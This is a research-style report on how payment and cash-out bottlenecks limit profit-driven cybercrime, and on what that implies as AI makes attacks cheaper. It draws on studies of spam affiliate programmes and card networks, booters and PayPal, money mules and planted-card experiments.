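# Payment bottlenecks as a limit on AI-enabled harm

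## What does it mean for a harm to be limited by payment?

Crime for profit has to end in a payment. A payment bottleneck exists wherever offenders could carry out more of a harmful activity than they can get paid for. Spammers who needed card processing faced one, as did ransomware gangs before cryptocurrency, thieves holding stolen bank passwords, and governments under sanctions. Computer security researchers have measured how such operations earn money, while legal scholars and political scientists have studied the banks and networks those earnings depend on. This research is newly useful because AI is making parts of many attacks cheaper. If payment limits an activity, cheaper attacks may not increase it much.

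The February 2016 theft from Bangladesh's central bank shows that attackers can break into a bank and still fail to collect most of the money they target. Thieves got into the bank's computers and ordered transfers of $951 million from its reserves at the New York Fed, part of the US central bank. Most of the orders failed, as Fortune (2016) reported, but $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines and went on into casinos. About $20 million more went to Sri Lanka, and Bangladesh eventually recovered that sum, according to Bangladesh Post. It later got back some $18 million from the Philippines and went to court for the rest. The break-in let the thieves order the transfers, but to keep the money they also needed banks that would execute the orders, accounts that would receive the funds, and a way to turn the balances into something nobody could recall, and they managed all of this for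 less than a tenth of the sum.

### From the attack to spendable money

Monetization is the process of turning an attack, a stolen asset or an illegal service into spendable money. Its last step is cash-out, after which the proceeds can be spent and nobody can recover them by reversing a payment. Both are part of a value chain, the sequence of steps and suppliers that a profit-seeking operation needs, from reaching a victim to spending the proceeds.

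*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) divides online fraud into six stages and matches them to nine communities on Dread, a discussion forum on the Tor anonymity network. An operation needs technical tools, stolen data such as card numbers, a method for exploiting that data, and forged identity documents to get past checks. It then has to carry out the fraud against a bank or shop, and finally extract and launder the money. Of roughly 50,000 accounts in the study, 71.6% posted about a single stage and only 8.8% about three or more. Forum posts are an imperfect guide to what people do or earn, but the pattern fits a trade in which offenders buy the steps they cannot perform, and so depend on suppliers they could lose.

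### How the money moves

*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), a study of the businesses behind spam, describes the five parties to a card payment. The cardholder gives a card number to the merchant, who passes it to the acquiring bank, which is the merchant's own bank for card payments. The acquiring bank then uses a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to request authorization from the issuing bank, which gave the cardholder the card. If the issuing bank approves, it sets the money aside. The money usually moves about a day later, when the banks settle a batch of payments together.

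A cardholder can contest a payment for months afterwards. If the payment is reversed, which is called a chargeback, the merchant bears the loss first, but the acquiring bank pays if the merchant has vanished. Acquiring banks therefore have reason to be selective, and many refuse lines of business with a record of fraud and complaints. Others accept them but charge more. A processor for high-risk merchants may take 10% or more of each sale, while an ordinary shop pays under 2%, and will commonly hold back another 10% of revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover future losses.

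Bank transfers can also be reversed, at least for a while. Banks reversed $1.8 million of the $2 million that thieves took from one American firm, Global Title Services. In the United States, Regulation E limits a consumer's loss from an unauthorized electronic transfer to $50 if the consumer reports it promptly. *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) argues from this rule that banks must make irreversible, untraceable transfers hard to carry out. If a password were enough to make one, any dishonest customer could send savings to a hidden account, report a theft and collect a refund, and banks could not survive that. The obstacles that stop dishonest customers also stop thieves. The argument applies only to transfers that the account holder did not authorize, so it does not cover authorized push payments, in which a deceived victim makes the transfer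 personally.

Thieves get around the problem by using money mules, people whose accounts receive stolen money and who pass it on. Florêncio and Herley give the example of a $9,000 transfer from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and wires $8,100 to the thief. The wire requires the mule's signature, so the mule cannot later disown it. When the victim complains, the victim's bank refunds the $9,000 and recovers it from the mule, leaving the mule $8,100 down and the thief $8,100 up. If the mule cannot pay, a bank is left with the debt. The mule has in effect converted a payment that banks could reverse into one that they could not. Because banks soon freeze an account that receives stolen money, a thief needs a steady supply of new mules.

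Cryptocurrency lets the holder of a digital key send funds directly to another user without going through a bank, and no bank can undo the transfer once the network has confirmed it. But rent and wages still mostly have to be paid in ordinary money, so users depend on on-ramps, which are services that turn ordinary money into cryptocurrency, and off-ramps, which turn it back. Stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to an ordinary currency such as the dollar, bring back some central control because the company that issues one can usually freeze balances.

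Two sets of legal duties apply to all these channels. KYC (know your customer) rules require a financial firm to identify and verify its customers. AML (anti-money-laundering) rules require it to monitor payments, report suspicious ones and in some cases block them. According to Florêncio and Herley, American banks applying these rules have asked for government identification, a Social Security number and a branch visit before opening an account, which makes accounts in false names possible but slow and risky to obtain. The duties extend well beyond ordinary banks. Denton's post on the Bank of England's staff blog, *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, lists clearing banks, card networks, payment messaging systems and exchanges among the firms that must watch for illegal flows and restrict them.

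### A simple model

A profit-seeking attack has a simple budget. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, write the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a weakness and building the tool to exploit it. They count the cost of monetizing the attack inside the profit per victim. Splitting the terms further gives:

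profit = attempts × success rate × amount × share kept after cash-out − costs

Read literally, the formula implies that ten times as many attempts bring ten times the income. That holds only while every later stage can handle the extra volume. If cash-out has a limit, the number of paying successes is whichever is smaller, the successful attacks or the cases the operation can cash out:

profit = min(attempts × success rate, cash-out capacity) × amount × share kept − costs

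A hypothetical criminal operation can break into 1,000 bank accounts a week but has only enough money mules to empty 20. Each emptied account yields $5,000, of which the operation keeps 60%, or $3,000, after mules' commissions and reversed transfers. Its only other cost is $10 per break-in.

| Change | Break-ins per week | Accounts emptied | Income | Cost of break-ins | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
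| Starting point | 1,000 | 20 | $60,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Break-ins ten times cheaper, same number | 1,000 | 20 | $60,000 | $1,000 | $59,000 |
| Break-ins ten times cheaper, same budget | 10,000 | 20 | $60,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Half as many break-ins | 500 | 20 | $60,000 | $5,000 | $55,000 |
| Half the cash-out capacity | 1,000 | 10 | $30,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |

A tenfold fall in the cost of break-ins raises profit by 18% at most and does not change the amount stolen. Halving cash-out capacity halves the amount stolen and cuts profit by 60%. Better passwords that halved the number of break-ins would slightly raise profit, because the operation would waste less effort on accounts it could never empty. Break-ins would have to fall by more than 98%, to below 20 a week, before income fell at all. *Phishing and Money Mules* (Florêncio and Herley, 2016) similarly concludes that,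 in real account theft, a small reduction in compromised accounts will not reduce fraud until accounts become scarcer than the means of draining them.

Assuming a fixed yield of $5,000 leaves out one benefit of cheap break-ins. A thief who has broken into 10,000 accounts but has mule capacity for only 20 can choose the 20 richest. If this raised the average yield to $8,000, income would rise to $96,000 with no new mules. Mules limit this gain too, since a mule can pass on only so much money before a bank becomes suspicious. Thieves using mules in the United States favoured transfers just under $10,000, the level above which banks had to file a report.

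The model fails more seriously when offenders respond to the limit by buying more cash-out capacity. Each additional account an operation empties is worth $3,000 to it. If it could recruit another mule for $500, it would keep recruiting, and the limit of 20 would soon disappear. An operation short of funds could even pay for this recruitment with the $9,000 a week it saves on cheaper break-ins. So a bottleneck lasts only if extra capacity is expensive, or becomes expensive as the operation grows.

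In *Combating Organized Platform Abuse*, He and Loh (2026) argue that the difficulty of cashing out usually limits organized fraud. Software can create thousands of fake accounts at a falling cost per account, but each new merchant account needs its own identity check, and each money mule has to be recruited and managed individually. They conclude that organized fraudsters cannot combine large scale, low cost and widely dispersed cash-out, and that most will save money by reusing a few cash-out points. He and Loh, who work for the Asian ride-hailing and payments company Grab, tested the idea on two past frauds. In one, which involved abuse of promotions, a warning sign was right only 16% of the time when applied to individual users, but more than 91% of the time when they looked for merchants where it clustered. Two incidents cannot establish a general law, and He and Loh expect the constraint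 to weaken where money can leave without a serious identity check, such as through lax cryptocurrency off-ramps or automated resale of digital goods.

### What makes a stage a chokepoint

A bottleneck limits the operation that has it. Governments and companies that want to limit many operations at once need a chokepoint, which is a step that many operations share, that few suppliers provide, and that is slow or expensive to replace. A bottleneck may not be a chokepoint. Money mules are scarce, for example, but recruiters can find them almost anywhere and there is no central supplier to shut down. Banks are a better place to apply pressure because every mule needs a bank account.

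Payment systems tend to become concentrated for reasons unrelated to crime. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains why global networks form hubs. A payment service becomes more useful as more people join it, newcomers join the services that are already well connected, and the firms at the centre learn more than their rivals. Visa, Mastercard and SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to send each other payment instructions, all grew this way. The theory does not extend to markets with many suppliers and no need for a shared network, which is one reason to doubt that it applies to money mules.

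A hub can give the state with authority over it two powers. The state can draw information from what passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and it can cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. In their account, the United States, acting with its allies, had both powers over financial messaging. In internet communications it could observe, but it lacked the domestic institutions to demand that other states be cut off. Payment controls also require both abilities, because someone must be able to tell criminal payments from ordinary ones and someone must have the technical and legal means to refuse the criminal ones. Denton finds that finance offers both and is also concentrated, and therefore suggests it as a place to control AI agents that hold money.

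Cutting an operation off from a supplier achieves little if it can find another within an hour, so the time and money needed to replace a supplier matter as much as the other factors. McCoy and colleagues compared how a spam-advertised shop would fare after losing its web address or its bank. The shop could replace a suspended web address within minutes for a few dollars. If it lost its bank, it could forfeit hundreds of thousands of dollars in held-back revenue and spend weeks arranging another. An operation also loses income until it finds a replacement. The invented operation above, with income of $60,000 a week, would lose about $60 in ten minutes without a website and $240,000 in four weeks without cash-out.

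Losses that offenders can recover from may still add up. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of how cybercriminals adopt AI, concludes from qualitative evidence that repeated disruption adds enough friction and cost to keep many operations from growing to an industrial scale, even though each disruption looks futile on its own.

Banks and card networks earn fees from the customers they would have to turn away, so they need an outside reason to do it. The standard analysis is by the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman, whose *Gatekeepers* (1986) defined gatekeeper liability as liability imposed on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with wrongdoers. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) summarizes his test for when such liability makes sense. The misconduct must be serious and practicable penalties unable to deter it; gatekeepers must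 lack sufficient reasons of their own to act; they must be able to stop it reliably, whatever alternatives the wrongdoer has; and they must be able to detect it at reasonable cost. Kraakman also counted the harm to innocent customers, which for payments means honest people who lose an account or never get one.

Offenders' alternatives are the hardest part of the test for payment controls to meet, because offenders may respond to a closed route by shifting to another payment method, victim, place or crime, which is known as displacement. Gatekeepers also have different legal duties. In Kraakman's terms, a bank that refuses an unidentified customer is a bouncer, while one that reports a suspicious payment is a whistleblower and need not stop anything. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) discusses a proposal, modelled on anti-money-laundering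 rules, under which lawyers and other gatekeepers would satisfy their duty simply by reporting their suspicions. Gatekeepers are also not automatically liable just because they are able to help. *Monopolistic Gatekeepers' Vicarious Liability* (2010) describes an American case in which card companies processed payments for websites selling infringing material and the court did not hold them vicariously liable.

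### Offenders' income and victims' harm

When a thief drains a bank account, the thief gains about as much as the victim loses, and reversing the transfer undoes both. Extortion can harm the victim even when the attacker isn't paid. In a ransomware attack, the attacker encrypts a company's files and demands money for the key. If the company refuses, it still has to rebuild its systems and do without them in the meantime.

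Suppose 100 companies are attacked for ransom in a year. Each spends $1 million on recovery whether or not it pays, and 30 of them also pay a ransom of $500,000. The attackers collect $15 million and the victims lose $115 million. A perfectly effective ban on payment would eliminate all of the attackers' income but only 13% of the victims' losses in the first year. It could reduce losses further only if attackers then gave up or switched to something less damaging, and some might instead attack more companies or choose victims more desperate to pay.

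*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates risk by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attacks each launches in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage a successful attack does. Attackers' earnings are not among these factors. A payment control can still lower the total by discouraging people from attacking or making them attack less often, but the damage from an attack already under way depends mainly on the victim's defences and backups.

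## Did cutting off card processing stop spam?

Cutting off card processing stopped part of the trade behind spam. In the winter of 2011–12, complaints made through the card networks crippled online sales of counterfeit software. Unlicensed pharmacies also lost their merchant accounts, but most found new ones. The two main studies covered the shops that spam advertised and did not measure the effect on the number of spam emails.

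Spam that advertises goods usually involves two businesses. A spammer sends the messages, often through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). An affiliate programme runs the online shop, takes payment, arranges delivery and pays the spammer a commission, typically 30% to 50% of each sale. If the programme cannot charge cards, all the spammers working for it go unpaid.

### Three banks

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues tried to find which of these businesses' suppliers would be hardest to replace. They gathered nearly 969 million web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010, visited the sites automatically and grouped those with matching pages. From these groups, they identified 45 affiliate programmes selling pharmaceuticals, replica luxury goods or software.

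The researchers then attempted 120 purchases, each with a different prepaid Visa card. The card issuer authorized 76 of these payments and gave the researchers the transaction records, which identified the acquiring bank for each. Of the 56 payments that settled, 49 led to a delivery.

The 76 payments went through only 13 acquiring banks. Levchenko and colleagues weighted each programme by the amount of spam advertising it and found that three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. Azerigazbank, in Azerbaijan, handled over 60% alone.

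That 95% is a share of spam sent, which may differ a lot from the share of money earned. It also covers only three kinds of goods, which accounted for about 38% of the addresses collected. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) cautioned that much spam does not sell goods directly and that spammers had recovered from major setbacks before.

Other suppliers were concentrated too. What set the banks apart was the difficulty of replacing them, as the figures from Levchenko and colleagues show:

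| Supplier | Concentration | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Domain registrar | One Russian firm registered almost 40% of the domains | Under $1 a domain in bulk, with about 900 accredited registrars to choose from |
| Web host | One Romanian firm hosted just over 10% of the web servers | From about $30 a month, available on demand |
| Acquiring bank | Three banks served over 95% of the goods | At least five days through a middleman, and days or weeks directly with a bank, plus setup fees and money held back |

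The researchers kept placing orders for four months after the main study. Many programmes changed banks in that time, but the researchers saw only one bank they had not seen before. This suggests that few banks would take such customers. It does not show how quickly a programme under pressure could find another bank, because nobody had yet begun a systematic campaign to close the accounts.

Levchenko and colleagues doubted that outsiders could persuade the acquiring banks to act quickly, because selling the goods might be legal where those banks operated. They suggested that the American banks that issued customers' cards could instead refuse certain kinds of online payment to a list of acquiring banks. A modest number of test purchases would keep the list current. American card issuers had already blocked some online gambling payments in a similar way.

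### Complaints through the card networks

The card networks instead used their contracts to put pressure on the acquiring banks. A brand owner would buy something from a suspect shop and send the evidence to the network. The network would trace the acquiring bank and tell it to deal with the merchant or face fines. A bank that kept breaking the rules could lose the right to open merchant accounts.

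Visa strengthened this threat in June 2011 by classifying online pharmacies as high-risk, raising its fines and requiring banks that took on new high-risk online merchants to have $100 million in equity capital. That September a trade body, the International AntiCounterfeiting Coalition, announced a shared portal where its members could report shops.

McCoy and colleagues, several of whom had worked on *Click Trajectories*, then followed 40 affiliate programmes for two years, 25 selling pharmaceuticals and 15 selling software. They attempted 676 orders, of which 429 succeeded. They also obtained records of about 170 complaints that brand owners had made from November 2011 onwards. In all but a few cases, the account named in the complaint disappeared within 30 days.

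Losing an account is expensive because of the holdback, the share of sales that the bank keeps in reserve against future losses. For example, a programme with card sales of $1 million a month and a 10% holdback for 180 days would have about $600,000 held at the bank at any time, and may lose all of it after a complaint of criminality. If its profit is a fifth of sales, that is three months' profit. McCoy and colleagues report that many forfeited holdbacks could exceed $1 million.

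A seller that keeps losing accounts forfeits less money each time, but it also loses trading days. Suppose each account lasts 30 days and a replacement takes 14 days to arrange. The seller can take cards on 30 days out of every 44 and forfeits a tenth of those sales, so it receives about 61% of its former revenue. Keeping spare accounts open at several banks reduces the interruption but adds fees and paperwork. One pharmacy programme, 33Drugs, spread its sales across four banks. Another, Mailien, used one account at a time, and the researchers' orders failed while it was switching accounts.

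### Why software sellers fared worse than pharmacies

McCoy and colleagues looked at 233 merchant accounts that had stopped processing orders, 48 of which had drawn complaints. For each one they checked whether the programme's next sale went through the same bank, went through another bank or never came. Recalculated from their counts, the results were:

| After the account stopped | All, no complaint (185) | All, complaint (48) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) | Pharmacy, no complaint (141) | Pharmacy, complaint (32) |
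|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same bank | 36% | 10% | 41% | 13% | 35% | 9% |
| Another bank | 45% | 69% | 41% | 50% | 47% | 78% |
| No further successful purchase | 18% | 21% | 18% | 38% | 18% | 13% |

Complaints clearly drove sellers away from their banks, but whether they drove sellers out of business depends on the product. After a complaint, 38% of software accounts had no successor that the researchers could buy through, about twice the share for software accounts that drew no complaint. For pharmacy accounts, the share was 13% after a complaint and 18% without one.

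The groups are small (the 38% is six of 16 accounts, and the 13% is four of 32), so chance could account for either difference. The comparison also covers only accounts that had already stopped, some perhaps because a bank had become concerned for other reasons. Some sellers had learned to spot test purchases, so a shop that refused the researchers might still have been selling to other customers.

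For software, the sellers' own messages are stronger evidence. In late November 2011, a programme called OEMPay told its affiliates that its bank had stopped working and that it would close while it looked for another. A participant on a Russian-language forum wrote that the sun was setting on the trade. A report a week later that all the software affiliate programmes had closed was exaggerated, since at least two kept their banks.

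McCoy and colleagues say one large software manufacturer's campaign worked because the company complained about every software programme and pursued each new account the programmes opened. A bank that specializes in risky merchants can tolerate an occasional complaint if the fees are high enough, but it has no reason to accept a merchant whose account is certain to attract a complaint within weeks. Because the campaign covered every programme, spammers also could not simply take their traffic to a competitor with working payments.

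Pharmacies faced a less complete campaign and had more money and experience to withstand it. PharmCash, a medium-sized programme, had accounts at banks in Mauritius and Georgia when complaints arrived in mid-November 2011. It lost both within two months and opened new accounts at the same banks. After another round of complaints it lost those too, but it moved to two banks in China and kept selling. Brand owners may also have complained first about the most prominent pharmacies, which were probably the best at finding new banks. That would help explain why so few of the targeted pharmacies stopped selling.

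### What the countermeasures cost

Complaints depended on test purchases, so sellers tried to screen out test buyers. Some pharmacies telephoned new customers before charging their cards. Others asked for identity documents or a prescription, and a few sold only to previous customers.

These checks also drove away real customers. When one programme began asking new customers for photo identification in January 2012, an affiliate reported that only about 10% of orders were completed. Another said that sales to new customers dropped to zero. These reports are rough evidence because they come from forum posts by angry salespeople, but the loss is easy to believe, since few people would send identity papers to a shop they found through spam. Selling only to existing customers was costlier still, since an earlier study had found that repeat orders could make up 30% of a pharmacy's sales.

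Some sellers exploited a gap in the complaints procedure. Only a brand's owner could complain about counterfeits, so two programmes that sold counterfeit software removed the complaining manufacturer's products, kept selling copies of other companies' software, and did not lose their banks. Pharmacies likewise began replacing branded drugs with generic versions, although many American customers would not recognize the generic names.

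Others disguised the kind of business they were in. Every card payment carries a code for the type of merchant, and in 2010 close to 90% of the pharmacy transactions in the study carried a correct one. After Visa singled out the pharmacy codes for scrutiny, almost half of the transactions over eight months were miscoded, and nearly 70% in the last two of those months. This would have weakened the *Click Trajectories* proposal, which relied on card issuers recognizing certain merchant codes. But miscoding breaks card-network rules whatever the shop is selling, so anyone could report it, and many banks closed such accounts as soon as they learned of them.

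Shops that lost card processing altogether tried money transfers, electronic cheques, cash on delivery, PayPal and Bitcoin. McCoy and colleagues found no sign that the software sellers who tried PayPal and Bitcoin succeeded. Customers had to be willing to use an unfamiliar method, and they could often find another shop that still took cards. An earlier study had found that a large online pharmacy received over 95% of its revenue through the card networks.

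### Could something else have closed the shops?

The software campaign coincided with the collapse of a bank that the software programmes used. Latvijas Krajbanka, in Latvia, failed in November 2011 along with its Lithuanian parent. Some sellers would therefore have lost their processing that month even if no one had complained about them. But the bank's failure does not explain why the researchers' orders kept failing after the sellers spread their payments over eleven new banks.

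Botnet takedowns are a less convincing explanation. Microsoft and US marshals shut down Rustock, one of the largest spam botnets, in March 2011, eight months before the software shops began to close. Botnet takedowns and better spam filters both reduce the number of people who see the advertisements and visit a shop, but neither prevents the shop from charging the cards of customers who reach the checkout. Arrests could have closed individual programmes, but they would not explain why accounts at many different banks disappeared within weeks of complaints that named them.

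A fall in the total amount of spam after 2011 would be poor evidence that pressure on banks had worked. Takedowns and filters affect the total directly, and a spammer who can no longer earn commission on software can advertise something else.

Sales of fake anti-virus software show how hard it can be to separate these causes. The software fills a victim's screen with false infection warnings until the victim pays, usually by card, for a useless product. Victims could dispute the charge, so the sellers had to keep disputes rare enough to avoid losing their merchant accounts. Stone-Gross, Abman and colleagues found in *The Underground Economy of Fake Antivirus Software* that the sellers refunded victims who complained persistently. Some victims therefore got their money back because of card rules, even while the fraud continued.

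Krebs on Security (2011) reported that a distributor could pay $75 to have the software installed on 1,000 computers. If one victim in 50 paid, a rate that also appeared in the sellers' recruitment advertisements, the distributor would earn at least $500 in commission. Cutting the price of installations by 90% would raise the profit from $425 to about $493, whereas losing card processing would eliminate it.

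In the summer of 2011, several of these businesses closed or said they could no longer process cards reliably. One told its distributors on 2 July that large sums were stuck in banks or in processing. The security company Enigma Software counted 60% fewer new incidents than in June, according to eWeek's *Fake Antivirus Declines After June Raids Shut Down Credit Card Payments* (2011). CIO reported that Kaspersky Lab, another security company, saw attacks fall from 50,000–60,000 a day to under 10,000. Both companies counted what their own products and customers encountered, but both recorded a decline.

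The cause is much less clear. Police in the United States and seven other countries had just seized computers from a gang that made $72 million from fake anti-virus software. Search engines had also improved their filtering. On 23 June, Russian police arrested Pavel Vrublevsky, co-founder of the payment company ChronoPay, on suspicion of hiring a hacker to attack a competitor. A source involved in the later search of ChronoPay's offices told Krebs on Security that its staff had been running customer support for fake anti-virus programmes. His arrest may have acted as a payment control because it disrupted a company that several sellers appear to have relied on.

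Krebs on Security (2011) pointed out that the shortage of card processors left many people whose computers were already infected unable to pay to make the warnings stop, so they had to work out how to remove the software themselves. The article also predicted that distributors who could not get paid by card would find another way to make money.

### PayPal and denial-of-service attacks for hire

Researchers later tried the same method on booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. A customer enters a target's address, and the booter floods the target with traffic until it goes offline. For *Stress Testing the Booters* (2015), Karami, Park and McCoy bought subscriptions from 15 booters. The cheapest monthly plan at each site cost between $2.50 and about $19. Most booters took payment mainly through PayPal.

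From April 2014 the researchers monitored the PayPal accounts of 23 fairly stable booters. After about six weeks they began reporting the accounts to PayPal, which investigated and froze them and any money in them. The average life of an account fell from nearly eight days to about three. Before the reports began, 70% to 80% of the booters could accept PayPal payments on a typical day. That share dropped to around half within a day or two, and later ranged from 10% to 30%. Seven of the 23 shut down.

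There was no comparison group of booters that PayPal left alone, and some might have closed anyway. But the timing is hard to explain as coincidence, and booter operators blamed frozen accounts. One closed site told visitors that its owners had been paying for servers with their own money.

Most of the others added Bitcoin, but many also kept opening PayPal accounts and losing the money in them. They probably would not have done this if their customers had been happy to pay in Bitcoin. One booter used 22 accounts after the reports began, and these lasted less than two days on average.

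A leaked database from vDOS, a large booter, later showed the effect on sales. *Booted* (Brunt, Pandey and McCoy) reports that vDOS took in more than $597,000 over two years and launched 915,000 attacks. PayPal's action began to hurt vDOS in August 2015. Krebs on Security (2017) reported that monthly revenue fell from a peak of over $42,000 to just over $20,000 in the last full month on record.

In that first month, PayPal receipts were $12,458 below their recent average, while Bitcoin receipts rose by $6,360, replacing about half the loss. vDOS also tried other companies that could take cards. Receipts through them fell from $18,167 in September 2015 to $1,700 the following June, probably because the companies closed vDOS's accounts once they realized what it was selling. *Undermining Cybercrime*, by Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, examined the same database and found that customers who had used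 regulated payment methods were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin.

Attacks fell too, from just under 100,000 a month to just under 60,000. This matters more than the lost revenue because attacks are a direct measure of harm. Some of vDOS's former customers may have moved to other booters, however, and its database could not show that. The database also recorded what customers paid, which may be more than the owners received. An anonymous commenter on the Krebs article claimed that less than half of the PayPal money had reached the owners. If that is true, their income may not have fallen much.

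Seizing booters' web addresses has had a shorter effect. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found only a temporary fall in attack traffic after the FBI seized 15 booter domains in December 2018. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied a larger operation that seized about 60 domains in two waves. Over half the sites in the first wave came back, typically within about 20 hours, according to *Taking Down Booters*, Light Blue Touchpaper's summary of the study. Visits to the seized sites and their replacements fell by 80% to 90%, but attacks worldwide fell by only 20% to 40% and recovered after about six weeks. The second wave had almost no measurable effect on attacks.

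vDOS's sales, by contrast, were still depressed almost a year after PayPal acted. The comparison favours payment controls, though it sets one booter against attacks across the whole world. Payment was not the only pressure that worked, either. Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the booters*, found that widespread arrests, police advertising and the closure of a forum's booter marketplace also reduced attacks.

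Visitors to the seized sites rarely hid their location, and the Cambridge researchers took this as a sign that most were young and inexperienced rather than committed criminals. Such customers may give up if they cannot pay in a familiar way, which helps explain why payment mattered. Karami and colleagues expected that blocking payments between criminals would be less effective, since criminals have stronger reasons to learn an alternative.

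Booters have survived all of this. In September 2026 the US Justice Department seized NightmareStresser, four years after taking another domain connected to it. Security researchers had put its user count at more than 550,000 (Greig, 2026, *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*). Its prices ran from €25 to €19,999.

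## Why does so much stolen access never become stolen money?

Thieves steal far more bank passwords and card numbers than they turn into cash. In the United States around 2010, the main reason was probably a shortage of money mules. Banks could reverse a transfer made with a stolen password, so a thief needed a mule to send the money on before that happened, and recruiting mules was much slower than stealing passwords. Other thieves face different obstacles, because card thieves can sometimes do without mules and cryptocurrency thieves control the money as soon as they move it.

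### Plenty of passwords, few mules

Florêncio and Herley based their argument on the large gap between the number of stolen passwords and the number of mules. Researchers who watched a single botnet, Torpig, for ten days had found 8,310 stolen bank passwords, a rate of about 303,000 a year. The journalist Brian Krebs, who had interviewed more than 150 mules, reported that most handled only one transfer, worth just under $10,000 to the gang. At that rate, emptying every account exposed by Torpig would have taken about 300,000 mules a year. The technology company Cisco put the ratio of stolen credentials to mule capacity at up to 10,000 to one, though this was an estimate of the extreme and not a measurement.

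Even a completed transfer was often not final. Florêncio and Herley list five thefts from American organizations, totalling about $5 million, in which banks blocked or reversed about 80% of the money, and at least 68% in each case. A journalist chose these cases to write about, so the average may be unrepresentative.

A thief could try to avoid mules by taking sums too small for the victim to notice. But stealing $10,000 in steps of $10 takes 1,000 transfers. If the victim has a probability p of noticing each one, the chance that all of them go unnoticed is (1 − p)^1000. For that chance to be at least 50%, p must be below 0.07%, or about one in 1,400, and few thieves could count on victims noticing so rarely.

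### Cheap passwords and the value of protecting them

If mules are scarce, stolen passwords should be cheap, because thieves who cannot empty the accounts they already have gain little by buying more. Advertised prices fit this. One seller offered access to accounts holding $10 million for $500. The security company Symantec counted offers totalling $163 million, about 3% of the $5.3 billion at which it valued the accounts. Florêncio and Herley treat 5% as a rough upper limit, which would leave at least 95% of the value for whoever can empty the account.

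Cisco's ratio implies an even lower value. If there is one mule for every 10,000 stolen passwords, and each mule passes on $10,000, the average password brings in $1.

Low prices could also mean that many of the passwords on sale are fake or already used. A buyer who expects nine in ten to be worthless will offer a tenth of what they would pay for working ones, however many mules are available. Florêncio and Herley note that cheating was common in these markets and that they knew of no published observation of a completed sale. This weakens their argument from the prices, which are consistent with a mule shortage but don't prove one.

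In their example, the mule keeps only 10% of the transfer, which seems too little for the scarcest part of the operation. The pay is probably this low because many mules think they have a real job and do not know that the bank will later reclaim the whole sum from them. Someone who understood the risk would presumably demand much more than $900 to take on a debt of $9,000. The shortage is of people who will believe the story, and a higher commission may not produce many more of them.

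Florêncio and Herley compare stolen passwords to a large lake and mules to the narrow pipe that drains it. If there were 10,000 stolen passwords for every mule, better security would have to prevent more than 99.99% of password thefts before thieves ran short of passwords. Extra protection for the richest accounts could still help, since thieves with few mules will choose those first. Preventing a theft also spares the customer the trouble of sorting it out, even if the bank would have refunded the money.

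The argument covers only American consumers' accounts. Small businesses did not have the same right to a refund and often bore the loss. Florêncio and Herley estimated that thieves would make $125 million a year if they took $10,000 from each of 1% of the country's 1.25 million small and medium-sized businesses annually.

### Experiments with planted cards

A thief with a stolen card number can buy things without first moving money through a mule's bank account. Researchers have let thieves steal cards to test how often they do this.

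*Checkout Checkup*, by Rouge, Yeung and colleagues at the US Federal Trade Commission, examines web skimming, in which malicious code on a shop's website copies customers' card details. The researchers found 50 online shops that appeared to contain such code, entered a different card at each between May and July 2018, and watched the cards until March 2019. In an earlier trial, they had posted 33 cards on a public website and watched them for two weeks.

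In *Card-Not-Present Fraud resulting from Smishing Attacks*, Agarwal and Vasek (2025) studied phishing by text message. A British mobile operator gave them messages it had blocked, most of which were fake notices from parcel companies. In July 2024, they entered 12 test cards on 12 of the websites that the messages linked to.

| | Skimmed at shops | Posted publicly | Entered at phishing sites |
|---|---|---|---|
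| Cards exposed | 50 | 33 | 12 |
| Cards thieves tried to use | 15 | 30 | 8 |
| Attempted charges seen | 45 | 402 | 36 |
| Total value of attempts | $1,342.91 | $12,736.33 | £427.85 |
| Time to first attempt | 16 days for one card, at least 50 for the rest | 3 to 8 days | Same day for five cards, up to 9 days for the others |

The amounts are a poor measure of what thieves earn. Of the 50 cards in the skimming study, 18 were empty and 32 held $20 each. The researchers could see failed charges on the empty cards, but they usually could not see attempts to spend more than the balance on the $20 cards, so the totals are minimums. One thief tried to charge $100 to an empty card eight times in a row at a gaming shop, and those failed charges make up 60% of the total value. In the phishing study, every attempt failed because the bank had deliberately supplied the wrong expiry dates.

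The long delay after skimming could reflect a backlog of stolen cards, which would fit the idea that access is plentiful. It could also be deliberate, since Rouge and colleagues suggest that waiting makes it harder for banks to work out which shop leaked the cards. When the researchers posted cards where anyone could take them, thieves acted within days, probably because someone else might use the cards first.

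Some of the phishing thieves were faster still, with one trying a card within ten minutes. Another tried the same card 18 times, including at exactly 11:06 on seven days, which suggests an automated script. Several attempted purchases were for services useful for running more scams: phone service, web hosting, a virtual private network (which hides a user's location) and an AI chatbot. A thief who needs these services can buy them with a stolen card and skip cash-out.

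Samples this small leave wide margins of error. Fifteen cards out of 50 is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 44%. For eight out of 12 it runs from about 39% to 86%. Even these ranges assume the researchers picked sites at random from all sites that steal cards. But one team used American shops running a particular type of software, and the other used British text messages from nine days in July.

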